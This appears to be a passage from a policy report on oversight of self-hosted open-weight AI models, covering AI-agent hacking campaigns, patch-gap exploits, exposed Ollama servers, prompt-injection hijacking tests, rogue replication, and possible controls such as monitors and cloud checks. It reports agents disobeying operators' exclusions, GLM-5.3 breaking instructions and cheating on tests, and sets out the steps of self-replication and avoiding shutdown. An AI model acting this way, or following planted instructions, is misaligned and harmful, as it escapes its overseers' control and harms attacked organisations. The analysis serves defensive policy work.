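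Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, traced a more selective campaign to Chinese-speaking attackers. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes their use of Cairn, a free security-testing framework that runs a model in a loop until it reaches a goal. The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and one line of instructions, and operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Thirteen of the 25 operations used GLM-5.2, and the rest used two versions of DeepSeek V4. The attackers told the models that every job was authorised testing, and none refused.

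They attacked at least 19 organisations and gained access to or took data from ten of them. At a US teachers' union, the agents reached more than a million member records. Unit 42 concludes that AI increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication, because the agents relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and old flaws. Still, one person or a small team had worked on 19 targets within two weeks.

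CrowdStrike, another security company, found a similar pattern in October. A group that it links to China used an agent framework called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, mostly with DeepSeek models, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine of them. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) also covers a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which Kaspersky investigated. The attackers broke in manually, then installed an implant that received commands from a language model, and three to four days later they controlled the network's administrator accounts.

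Only some of these agents were clearly self-hosted. An attacker using a DeepSeek model may be a customer of DeepSeek's own service. In one of the ARTEX intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. A home machine processing 1,000 tokens per second would need 16 days to do that, unless it could reuse earlier results, so a data centre probably did the work. In the Kaspersky case, the model reportedly ran on the attackers' own control server, which would make it self-hosted, but news reports don't always distinguish between a model and the framework that calls it.

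The best-documented case of self-hosting is a program Google described in November and calls exploit_agent. It compared old and new versions of popular website software to work out what each security update had fixed, then attacked sites that had not installed the update, without waiting for human approval. It used several language models, some of them on the operator's own computers, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Another clear case is the Malian surveillance platform Lakana 360, which kept working on local models after Anthropic closed its builder's account.

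PromptLock, which sometimes appears in lists of such attacks, was a laboratory prototype that researchers at New York University built for a study. The security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found the ransomware, which used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts. There was little sign of real attacks of this kind that year. In March 2026, Google's incident-response unit Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

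### Why nobody knows how common private misuse is

Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records for misuse, so their reports describe misuse of Claude and ChatGPT. Nobody has such records for models that people run privately. Google found exploit_agent because somebody had left its server open to the internet, with stolen data still on it. A more careful operator using the same program might never have appeared in a report.

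When an attacker runs an open-weight model locally, no provider can see the activity, but defenders can still see what the agent does on their network. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin therefore overstated the case when he told Axios that an attacker can run GLM-5.2 locally "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". However, defenders can't tell from the attack alone which model is behind it. Investigators learned which models ran the Cairn and ARTEX campaigns because they found the attackers' tools or recovered transcripts.

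Unequal detection rates could distort the published record. If providers detect one in three criminal operations on their services, while outside investigators trace one in thirty of those on private machines, ten published cases of each kind would represent 30 hosted operations and 300 private ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the number of published cases can't show which kind is more common.

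Forum posts also suggest that criminals are interested in running these models. In June, a week after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the posts, added that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs seen by then were not very good. The autumn campaigns came later, but their reliance on old weaknesses suggests that this was still partly true.

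Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* argues that defenders have at least a temporary advantage. It cites a Google finding that attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the software flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. This is somewhat reassuring, but the share of flaws exploited is a poor measure of harm, since the PaperCut attacker needed only two to breach 395 organisations. The editorial also says that many organisations take 30 to 60 days to fix a critical flaw, which gives an agent time to exploit it.

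### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox updates

An agent may be able to exploit a flaw before users can install the update that fixes it. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's public source code before the update containing them reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the patch gap.

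The researchers tested GLM-5.3 on six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model received only information that was public on the release date and had up to 48 hours. It succeeded against all six, each time building a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

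Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing once everything was set up. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal's starting costs could therefore be lower, but they would not be zero.

Two further results limit what the experiment shows. Epoch also spent around $100,000 on attacks on Google's Chrome browser, which failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with another that was not yet public. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later versions should be harder to attack. However, Epoch thought Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days after the study, might be better at this work than GLM-5.3.

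Epoch used copies of GLM-5.3 on hosting services, so this was not a test of self-hosting. None of the providers, including Z.ai, blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise. Somebody running the weights privately could do the same, but slow hardware might be a serious handicap. The attack loses its value once users have installed the update, and Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week.

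Closed models can also turn patches into attacks. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which built eight working exploits that let an attacker run code, which is more serious than reading a file. The model also got full control of Windows in eight of 21 attempts based on patches without source code. But Anthropic chose which organisations got Mythos Preview, while anyone can download GLM-5.3.

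Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

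Anthropic's most relevant result for self-hosting concerns GLM-5.3-Flash, which fits on two workstation cards. The researchers gave the model public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. It combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, and the work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The result is consistent with Epoch's failure with Chrome, because Anthropic's researchers chose flaws that were already known and a person helped. It suggests that an attacker would not need a data-centre server for every such job.

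### Model servers that strangers can use

Outsiders can also take over self-hosted models. Ollama, a popular free program for running models at home, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Its owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and many owners do so without requiring a password.

*Silent Brothers* describes a search for such servers by SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 kept turning up and accounted for three quarters of all observations.

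A separate count, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found only 10,600 hosts. The most likely reason is that Censys counted only hosts it could identify with high confidence, while the larger figure, 175,108, is a running total over almost ten months. That total may include some machines more than once, because home internet connections often change address. Censys also sent each of its hosts two harmless questions, and 1,500 answered at least one. The larger figure is much too high as an estimate of how many models a stranger could use on a given day.

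Just over 48% of the hosts in the larger study, or about 84,000, advertised support for tool calls. SentinelLABS considers tool access without proper login checks the most serious risk it found. But a scan can show only that a model can request tools, not that a harness is connected to carry out the requests, so a stranger could probably direct far fewer than 84,000 agents.

Even if an open server has no tools, a criminal can use it to write spam or phishing messages while its owner pays for the electricity and no provider checks the requests. If the owner has connected it to a collection of documents, a stranger may be able to use it to find out what they contain. Most of the models are small, however. The most common group had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 4-bit compressed formats made up 72% of the versions that the scans identified. Such models are good enough for phishing but much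 less capable than GLM-5.3.

Warning the owners is difficult. The researchers could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. Many of the others were on home connections, where no security team or cloud company can switch the machine off.

### Is a weaker model easier to hijack?

An attacker can also take over an agent without access to its server by planting instructions in something the agent will read. For example, an agent that sorts a company's email might open a message with instructions to forward every password it can find. This is called agent hijacking, and CAISI has tested how well open-weight models resist it.

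NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The attacker had one of four goals and could hide instructions in any of the three kinds of data. CAISI used a trial round to choose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, so that the final test would resemble an attack by someone who had prepared. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

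CAISI then used a program that invents attacks and improves them against one model. The program needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed US models. This part of the test used only one attacker goal and one place to hide the instructions, so it is weaker evidence than the first part.

As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the closed models had system-level safeguards, so the results don't show which weights are more robust. The operator of a self-hosted model could also add filters, which might close some of the gap.

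Tailored attacks probably threaten self-hosted agents more than the test results suggest. An attacker who knows which open-weight model a company uses can download the same weights and test attacks on them for weeks. The email the attacker then sends to the company's agent may already have worked many times in private. To practise on a closed model, the attacker has to send requests to its provider, which might notice them.

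A model's capability is a poor guide to how hard it is to trick. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). This agrees with CAISI's results, in which GLM-5.2 was more robust than DeepSeek's latest model although the two scored within a point of each other on the same questions.

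Robustness to hijacking seems to depend more on whether the developer trained for it than on the model's size or ranking, so an operator should ask for hijacking results for the exact model. Such results are hard to find for the small 4-bit models that most home users run. Compression makes some agents name the wrong tool more often, but whether it also makes them more likely to follow an attacker's instructions is not clear.

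### Agents that act against their operator's wishes

The PaperCut attacker's agents were supposed to avoid a list of 28 countries, most of them in the former Soviet region. GreyNoise found victims in several of these countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, and concluded that the agents had not followed their instructions. A mistake about a server's location could produce the same result. In either case, agents running on an open-weight model attacked organisations their operator wanted to spare.

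Laboratory tests have found similar behaviour. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, the company that tested Kimi K3 on a copy it hosted itself, later evaluated GLM-5.3's hacking ability and found that the model violated instructions and got some correct answers by cheating. Such behaviour does little damage in a test, but it would be a bigger problem in an agent that runs unattended and has been forbidden to touch certain systems.

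The most serious version of this danger is an agent that escapes its operator and keeps itself running. In a scenario METR calls rogue replication, the agent obtains a copy of its weights, earns or steals money, gets hold of computers, installs copies of itself on them and avoids being shut down. If the copies earn more than they cost to run, their number can grow.

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests, to measure the skills this would take. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. On the 11 tests the institute used to track models, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models reached more than 60% by the summer of 2025.

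Results differed between the steps, and open weights help with some steps much more than others:

| Step | Test results, mid-2025 | What changes with open weights and private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Included in the combined score | An agent can download them instead of having to steal them from a developer |
| Obtain money | Among the strongest results | Little, except that no provider sees the agent plan a fraud |
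| Obtain computers | Among the strongest results | The first copy may already have a machine, but more copies need more machines |
| Install and start a copy | Models struggled | The agent can use public software and instructions for running the model |
| Keep running and avoid shutdown | Models struggled | No provider can cut off the model, though cloud companies, network operators and police can still act |

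The combined score of 60% is not an agent's chance of escaping, because the agent would have to complete the whole chain without being caught. If it had a 60% chance at each of the first four steps, and these chances were independent, it would complete all four 13% of the time. If it could skip one of those steps by downloading its weights, that would rise to 22%. Both figures are only illustrations, since the real chances were lower on the later steps and the UK AI Security Institute says that its tasks are simpler than their real equivalents. The institute judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

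Models have improved since then, but the institute does not seem to have published RepliBench results for the leading open-weight models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from hacking tests, since breaking into a machine is one way for a model to get somewhere to run a copy of itself. Examples include Kimi K3's one complete attack on a simulated network and the July break-in by OpenAI's closed models. Neither case covers the last step, in which a copy has to survive for weeks while people look for it.

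The institute had also seen no model try to replicate without being told to. This is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because someone could download it, remove its refusals, rent the first server and tell the agent to replicate and support itself. This misuse would become a loss of control once the person could no longer stop the copies. With a closed model, the same person would first have to steal the weights or leave the agent dependent on an account that its provider can close.

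### How much protection does the hardware give?

The leading open-weight models need servers that are expensive and fairly easy to notice. A criminal who rents one leaves a billing record, and a rogue agent would need another such server for every independent copy of itself. An agent running on Kimi K3 would also have to transfer 1.56 TB of weights to each new server, which takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

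This argument applies more to mass replication than to misuse, because a single attacker needs only one machine, which need not be large. jyn.dev, a programmer's blog, estimates that hardware to run GLM-5.3-Flash costs $5,000 to $15,000, and cites a test in which the model generated about 20 tokens per second on a graphics card costing around $6,000. Many software developers and film editors own computers in that price range, so buying one would not attract attention. The post assumes that Flash is nearly as good at hacking as the full GLM-5.3 but has no benchmark results to support this.

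A rogue agent that ran on a smaller model could copy itself more easily, but it would find its other tasks harder. Qwen3.8-27B is only 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so the same connection could transfer it in under two minutes to any of the many gaming PCs that can run it. But Ellis found local Qwen models too unreliable to work unsupervised, so an agent running on one would be unlikely to run a profitable fraud and hide from investigators at the same time. Agents on the exposed Ollama servers would have the same limitation, since most of those servers have room only for small models. The limitation will offer less protection if small models keep improving at the rate they have since 2025.

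The best-known agents to leave their permitted scope in 2026 were OpenAI's closed models, running on OpenAI's own machines. Open weights were therefore not the cause, and keeping the weights private did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers run the most capable agents in very large numbers, sometimes with safeguards switched off for testing, so many of the first serious escapes are likely to happen on their machines.

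But the record of such incidents has the same bias as the record of misuse. OpenAI has staff who investigate what its agents did, and outsiders expect it to publish the results. A company that finds its self-hosted agent in a system it should not have entered may restart the agent and tell nobody. The PaperCut attacker had no reason to report that his agents had disobeyed him, and the public knows about it only because GreyNoise was investigating the crime.

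## What could provide oversight when there is no provider?

When an operator runs an agent on its own machines, other parties still have some control over it. The developer decides whether to publish the weights, cloud companies and chip makers supply the hardware, and websites and banks decide how to treat the agent. The operator can also build most of a provider's controls itself. Nearly all of these substitutes work only if the operator cooperates or needs something from the other party. An attacker with suitable hardware can avoid all of them except a developer's decision to withhold the weights and the defences of the systems it attacks.

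### Testing before release

Before it publishes the weights, a developer can still decide not to release a model. Outside testers can use the model on the developer's machines, measure what it can do and try to remove its safeguards. The developer then compares their results with a threshold. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), for instance, Meta commits not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause one of several catastrophes until it has reduced that risk. Such a commitment is strongest if the developer sets the threshold before it sees the results.

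Governments have often tested open-weight models only after their public release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after it was released, and AISI planned to run its full tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were out. Tests this late can warn defenders but can't affect the release. Developers have to withhold weights or add durable safeguards before release. An operator can't opt out of either measure, though it can download another developer's model instead.

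### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. It had trained GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, but on longer and more varied tasks. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 solved 105 of ExploitGym's 869 hacking tasks within the shorter of two time limits, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. A model can evidently become much more dangerous through further training alone, so a safety decision about one version can't be assumed to hold for the next.

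*The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* (Knight, 2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the new abilities would help defenders but also "create clear dual-use risks". Selected security partners would therefore evaluate the model first, in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai also planned to strengthen its safeguards and offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

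noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article by an Italian technology company, dates the release to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, which would make the delay 11 days. By 2 September, people had downloaded the model 94,403 times and several groups had published compressed versions.

Two weeks is enough time to find flaws but usually not to fix them. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by the day of the announcement, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Many organisations take 30 to 60 days to fix a critical flaw, so if a partner found one on the first day of the delay, many of its users would still have been exposed when the weights came out. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch, according to The Next Web, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

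The delay also added little to the time defenders already had. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in the spring, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That head start is part of the adaptation window, the time between a capability's first appearance in closed models and its wide availability. The window had lasted at least four months when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Z.ai's delay lengthened it by roughly a tenth.

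A short delay could still be valuable if the tests might stop the release. Z.ai announced the date along with the tests, which suggests that it expected to publish, although it could have postponed. The model card contains many benchmark scores but no findings from the security partners and no refusal rates. Two months later, Pogorelec reported that Irregular had run the published weights through 13 simulated attacks and the model had refused none of them. The delay therefore didn't produce a model that reliably refuses to help attackers. Z.ai's verified-user programme can restrict what people do on Z.ai's service, but anyone can run the published weights without joining.

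The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash makes the delay look even less useful. It had circulated on OpenRouter as Ox Alpha before Z.ai revealed its identity. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released Flash's weights before those of the full model. Z.ai may have tested Flash separately, but people who wanted a capable model for a workstation apparently didn't have to wait for the safety evaluation to end.

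A longer delay would have given outsiders more time to assess GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic followed on 29 September. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on 30 October. If Z.ai had waited two months, it would have had the first two before making its decision. But Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, ten weeks after GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI thought it might be better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting software. So even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, a comparable model might have come out only about ten weeks later, unless other developers had also held back.

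Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, six weeks after its release, according to Nathan Lambert (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak evidence that the delay worked, because six weeks is a short time and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

Z.ai's licence for the GLM-5.3 weights sets one lasting condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates have revenue over $10 billion in a 12-month period. noze notes that firms are exempt if they build the model into their own products or only relay requests to another host, and that Flash has a standard licence without the condition. The review could improve safeguards at the largest cloud companies, but it doesn't apply to anyone who runs the model privately, and a criminal would ignore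 the licence anyway.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

An attacker who wants to run Kimi K3 but can't afford a server will probably rent one, and its owner can ask who the customer is. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Like a bank, the company would collect identity documents, find out who owns a business that opens an account, and ask more questions when somebody wants a large cluster.

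The cloud company could do this without reading prompts. Heim and colleagues argue that it can use its billing and traffic data to estimate how much computation a customer used and whether the customer was training a model or running one. These estimates are most useful for large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks. An agent that breaks into networks and one that answers customers' emails would look much the same from outside if they ran on the same model.

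The cost of an attack also makes it hard to set a spending threshold for extra checks. A threshold of $100,000 would miss attacks like Epoch AI's on Firefox, which cost about $1,000 each, while one of $500 would affect a great many ordinary customers.

Cloud companies already check payment details and respond to abuse complaints, but signing up with an email address and a card is a much weaker identity check than a bank's. The November 2026 US chip rule is aimed at Chinese companies' access to computing, not at misuse by individual customers. An operator who buys hardware avoids customer checks completely, and a determined one who rents can use a stolen account, a front company or a cloud company with looser rules. The workarounds for renters all take effort and leave evidence, so customer checks may deter less committed attackers and help police afterwards.

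### What chips could report

Chip makers could put some oversight into the hardware. One proposal is to verify a chip's location by measuring how quickly it replies to a message:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time taken.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, and it may be much closer because processing also takes time. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

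Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install on its data-centre chips. Other proposals would give outsiders more control. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless their owner periodically obtains a new licence. This could turn off a smuggled cluster, but hackers who gained control of the licensing system could also disable legitimate data centres.

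These features would reveal where a chip is or how much it has run, but not what an agent was doing, so they would mainly help governments enforce export controls. They would also have little effect on workstations, because owners cannot add a secure key to cards they already have, and a machine that stays offline cannot report its location. Capable models run on workstation and gaming cards, so a government that wanted to track every machine able to run an agent would have to include millions of ordinary computers.

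### Checks by the services an agent uses

Most agents eventually need an outside service, such as a bank, a website or a shared code repository. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and logs of the agent's activity. A provider could supply all of these for a hosted agent. For agents that people run themselves, the paper suggests that cloud companies and the operators of tools and services could require these measures as a condition of access. A payment service, for example, could accept orders only from agents that identify the person responsible.

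A basic identifier can use digital signatures. The operator creates two keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The harness signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to confirm who sent it. If the agent causes trouble, the website can block that key without blocking everyone else. Self-hosters can do this as easily as large companies.

But a signature proves only that two requests came from someone holding the same key, and an operator who has been blocked can create a new key in seconds. To hold anyone responsible, a service has to know that a trusted organisation has tied the key to a real person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes such identity binding, along with ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. For instance, a bank that can reverse a payment limits the harm from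 an agent even if nobody was monitoring the agent when it paid.

In 2025, companies introduced several standards that cover parts of this. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare and others took to the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses signatures to identify automated visitors. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops recognise approved shopping agents. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect harnesses to tools, gained a login method that lets a service grant limited access and later revoke it. In February 2026, CAISI started a programme on agent standards, including identity and authorisation.

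These standards mostly help operators who want services to trust their agents. A hostile operator can leave out the signature and have the agent use an ordinary web browser, so that it looks like a person. Services could refuse all unsigned visitors, but this would also shut out most people. They could also accept only agents that a few large companies vouch for, which would make self-hosting much less useful and give those companies a lot of power.

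Checks that apply to everybody are harder to avoid. A bank can hold any unusually large transfer and phone the account holder, whether a person or an agent requested it. A website can require a second login step before it releases sensitive data. The person running the agent cannot switch these checks off, though the agent may still get through them, for example with stolen identity documents.

An attacker who breaks in doesn't ask for access, so the agents that attacked PaperCut had no reason to present an identifier. The relevant checks against them were up-to-date software, strong passwords and someone to notice unusual activity on the network.

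### A firm that runs its own coding agent

An organisation that wants to oversee its own agents can do much of what a provider does. Suppose the company that makes the billing program now runs GLM-5.3 on its own server, and each night its agents work on 20 reported faults.

The company first tests whether the agent obeys restrictions. Irregular recommends this before granting an agent more access or autonomy, because GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit ban on reproducing code from memory. The company gives the agent 50 old faults to fix and tells it never to change the payments folder. The agent obeys all 50 times. Even so, at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of disobedience could still be almost 6%, which would mean about one violation a night if the agent does 20 jobs a night.

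The company therefore doesn't rely on instructions. Each agent works in a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the code, and the payments folder is read-only. The machine holds no customer records or passwords and can reach only an internal store of approved software packages. Z.ai took similar precautions in its hacking tests. It deleted the code's version history and allowed connections only to a few sites, such as pypi.org, which supplies Python packages, "to prevent the agent from cheating".

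The agent's login expires after four hours and lets the agent propose changes but not add them to the finished program. A programmer reviews every proposal. The harness sends each prompt, reply, reasoning trace and command to a log on another server, where the agent's account can add entries but cannot edit or delete them.

No one at the company will read 20 long records every morning, so a second model does it. Language models can catch things that fixed rules handle badly. On one of its benchmarks, Z.ai had a language model inspect the solutions after a check for certain code patterns flagged legitimate work. The self-hosting company could also use Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French developer Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It would still need a tool that can interpret commands, since harmless-looking text can describe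 a command that deletes a database.

False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty. If each job takes 100 steps, the monitor checks 2,000 steps a night. Suppose one step in 2,000 is a real violation, the monitor catches 80% of violations, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. It would raise about 20 false alarms a night and catch a real violation on four nights out of five, so only about one alert in 26 would be real. The company could pause the affected jobs automatically and have someone review them in the morning. This is practical for bug fixes but less so for an agent that answers customers.

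A planted instruction that deceives the agent may also deceive the monitor if both are copies of GLM-5.3. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write code that might contain hidden flaws, and used GPT-3.5, a weaker but more trusted model, to help choose which code should receive a limited number of human checks. This caught most of the flaws in their experiments. The company could similarly use a smaller model from another developer as its monitor.

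Now suppose an attacker files a fake fault report telling the agent to send the customer list to an outside website. The agent believes the report and looks for the list, which isn't on its machine. It then tries to connect to the website, but the network blocks the connection. The monitor flags the attempt and pauses the job, and the security team finds the fake report in the log. The company has stopped the attack without a provider and without relying on the model to recognise the trick.

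A subtler attack might succeed if the fake report persuaded the agent to add a small weakness to the login page. The agent would stay within its permissions, so the company would depend on the monitor or a tired programmer to notice the weakness. The program's tests probably wouldn't help, because the login page would still work.

Outside auditors and insurers have a reason to check that these controls exist. An auditor could pick ten jobs at random, compare the log with the finished changes and ask who responded to each alert. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, published a standard for agents in 2025 and offers insurance linked to audits against it. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, if the operator lets agents approve their own changes. However, standard clauses that took effect in January 2026 let US insurers exclude generative AI harm from ordinary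 liability policies. Firms that don't buy special cover may therefore have no insurance against such harm and no audit of their controls.

### Careful, careless and hostile operators

The company in the example operates its agent carefully. A careless operator would run the same agent on a programmer's own account with every permission enabled, and a hostile one would use it to attack somebody else.

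| Substitute | Careful operator | Careless operator | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld or delayed weights | Waits or uses another model | Waits or uses another model | Waits or uses another model |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Minor inconvenience | Cloud company can trace the renter after a complaint | Needs a false identity, a lax company or its own hardware |
| Location or reporting features in chips | Little effect | Little effect | Avoids them with ordinary graphics cards |
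| Agent identifiers | Help services trust the agent | Work if the harness adds them automatically | Leaves them out |
| Checks that services apply to everyone | Occasional delays | Limit the damage | Cannot decline them, but may get past them |
| The operator's own controls | Can replace much of a provider's oversight | Only the default settings apply | Has no reason to protect others |

For careless operators, default settings probably matter most. Many owners of Ollama servers have opened them to the internet without a password, and Ollama's developers could require one. Harness developers could have every agent start in an isolated environment and ask for confirmation before it deletes files. People can override these defaults, but many won't bother. Developers can also set them without knowing who is using their software.

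Nothing on this list replaces a provider's ability to read a hostile operator's requests and close the account. Delays and customer checks can make an attack slower or more expensive, but the people who run the targeted systems are the most able to stop it. They also benefit from open weights, since a security team can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a hospital's software just as a criminal can. The hospital still has to install the fixes.

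## What do governments require of open-weight releases and of those who run them?

Most legal duties fall on the developer of an open-weight model when it publishes the weights. As of early December 2026, the European Union, the United States and China leave a company largely free to run such a model on its own machines without monitoring what the model does. General law on hacking, fraud and personal data still applies to the model's actions as an agent. The table covers only rules aimed at AI or at the chips it runs on.

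| | Developer | Host | Modifier | Private operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Copyright policy and summary of training data; testing and incident reports for the largest models | No separate duties for serving an unmodified model | A developer's duties, but only after very heavy retraining | Bans on certain uses, some disclosure duties, and oversight duties for high-risk uses that are not yet in force |
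| United States | State reporting laws for the largest training runs; no general federal duty | Data centres must check for large Chinese customers | Nothing, unless its own training is on the scale of a frontier model | Nothing, except in some government work |
| China | Registration before exporting listed technology; licences later, if the draft becomes law | Content and security rules for services to the Chinese public | The same export rules, if it sends its version abroad | Not covered by the rules for public AI services |

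### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates models separately from the systems people build with them. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model has to document it for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, only the copyright policy and the training data summary are still required.

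Models with systemic risk, which the Act considers capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, lose this exemption. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a training run. The developer must then also notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although this protection has little purpose once anyone can download the weights. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026), the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold.

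The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models from the exemption if their licences restrict use above a certain scale. GLM-5.3 probably does not qualify, because its licence requires the largest hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai. GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard licence and could qualify if it stays below the systemic-risk limit.

The same guidelines explain when a company that modifies a model counts as the developer of a new one. As a rule of thumb, this happens if

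compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original.

If the modifier cannot find out how much compute the original model's training used, and the model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses thousands of times less compute, so hardly any company that adapts a large model to its own documents takes on a developer's duties.

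Under the EU AI Act, a company that runs a self-hosted agent is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority, but someone who uses a model at home for private purposes is not. A deployer's duties depend on what the system does. Article 5 bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and Article 50 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The Act classifies other uses, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, keep the automatic logs for at least six months and suspend use if they find a serious risk. The Article 26 duties resemble the careful operator's controls in the previous section, but they are not yet in force and would not apply to an agent that repairs billing software.

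Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would end access to a hosted model in Europe, but copies of an open-weight model would remain after the official download page was removed. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

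### The United States

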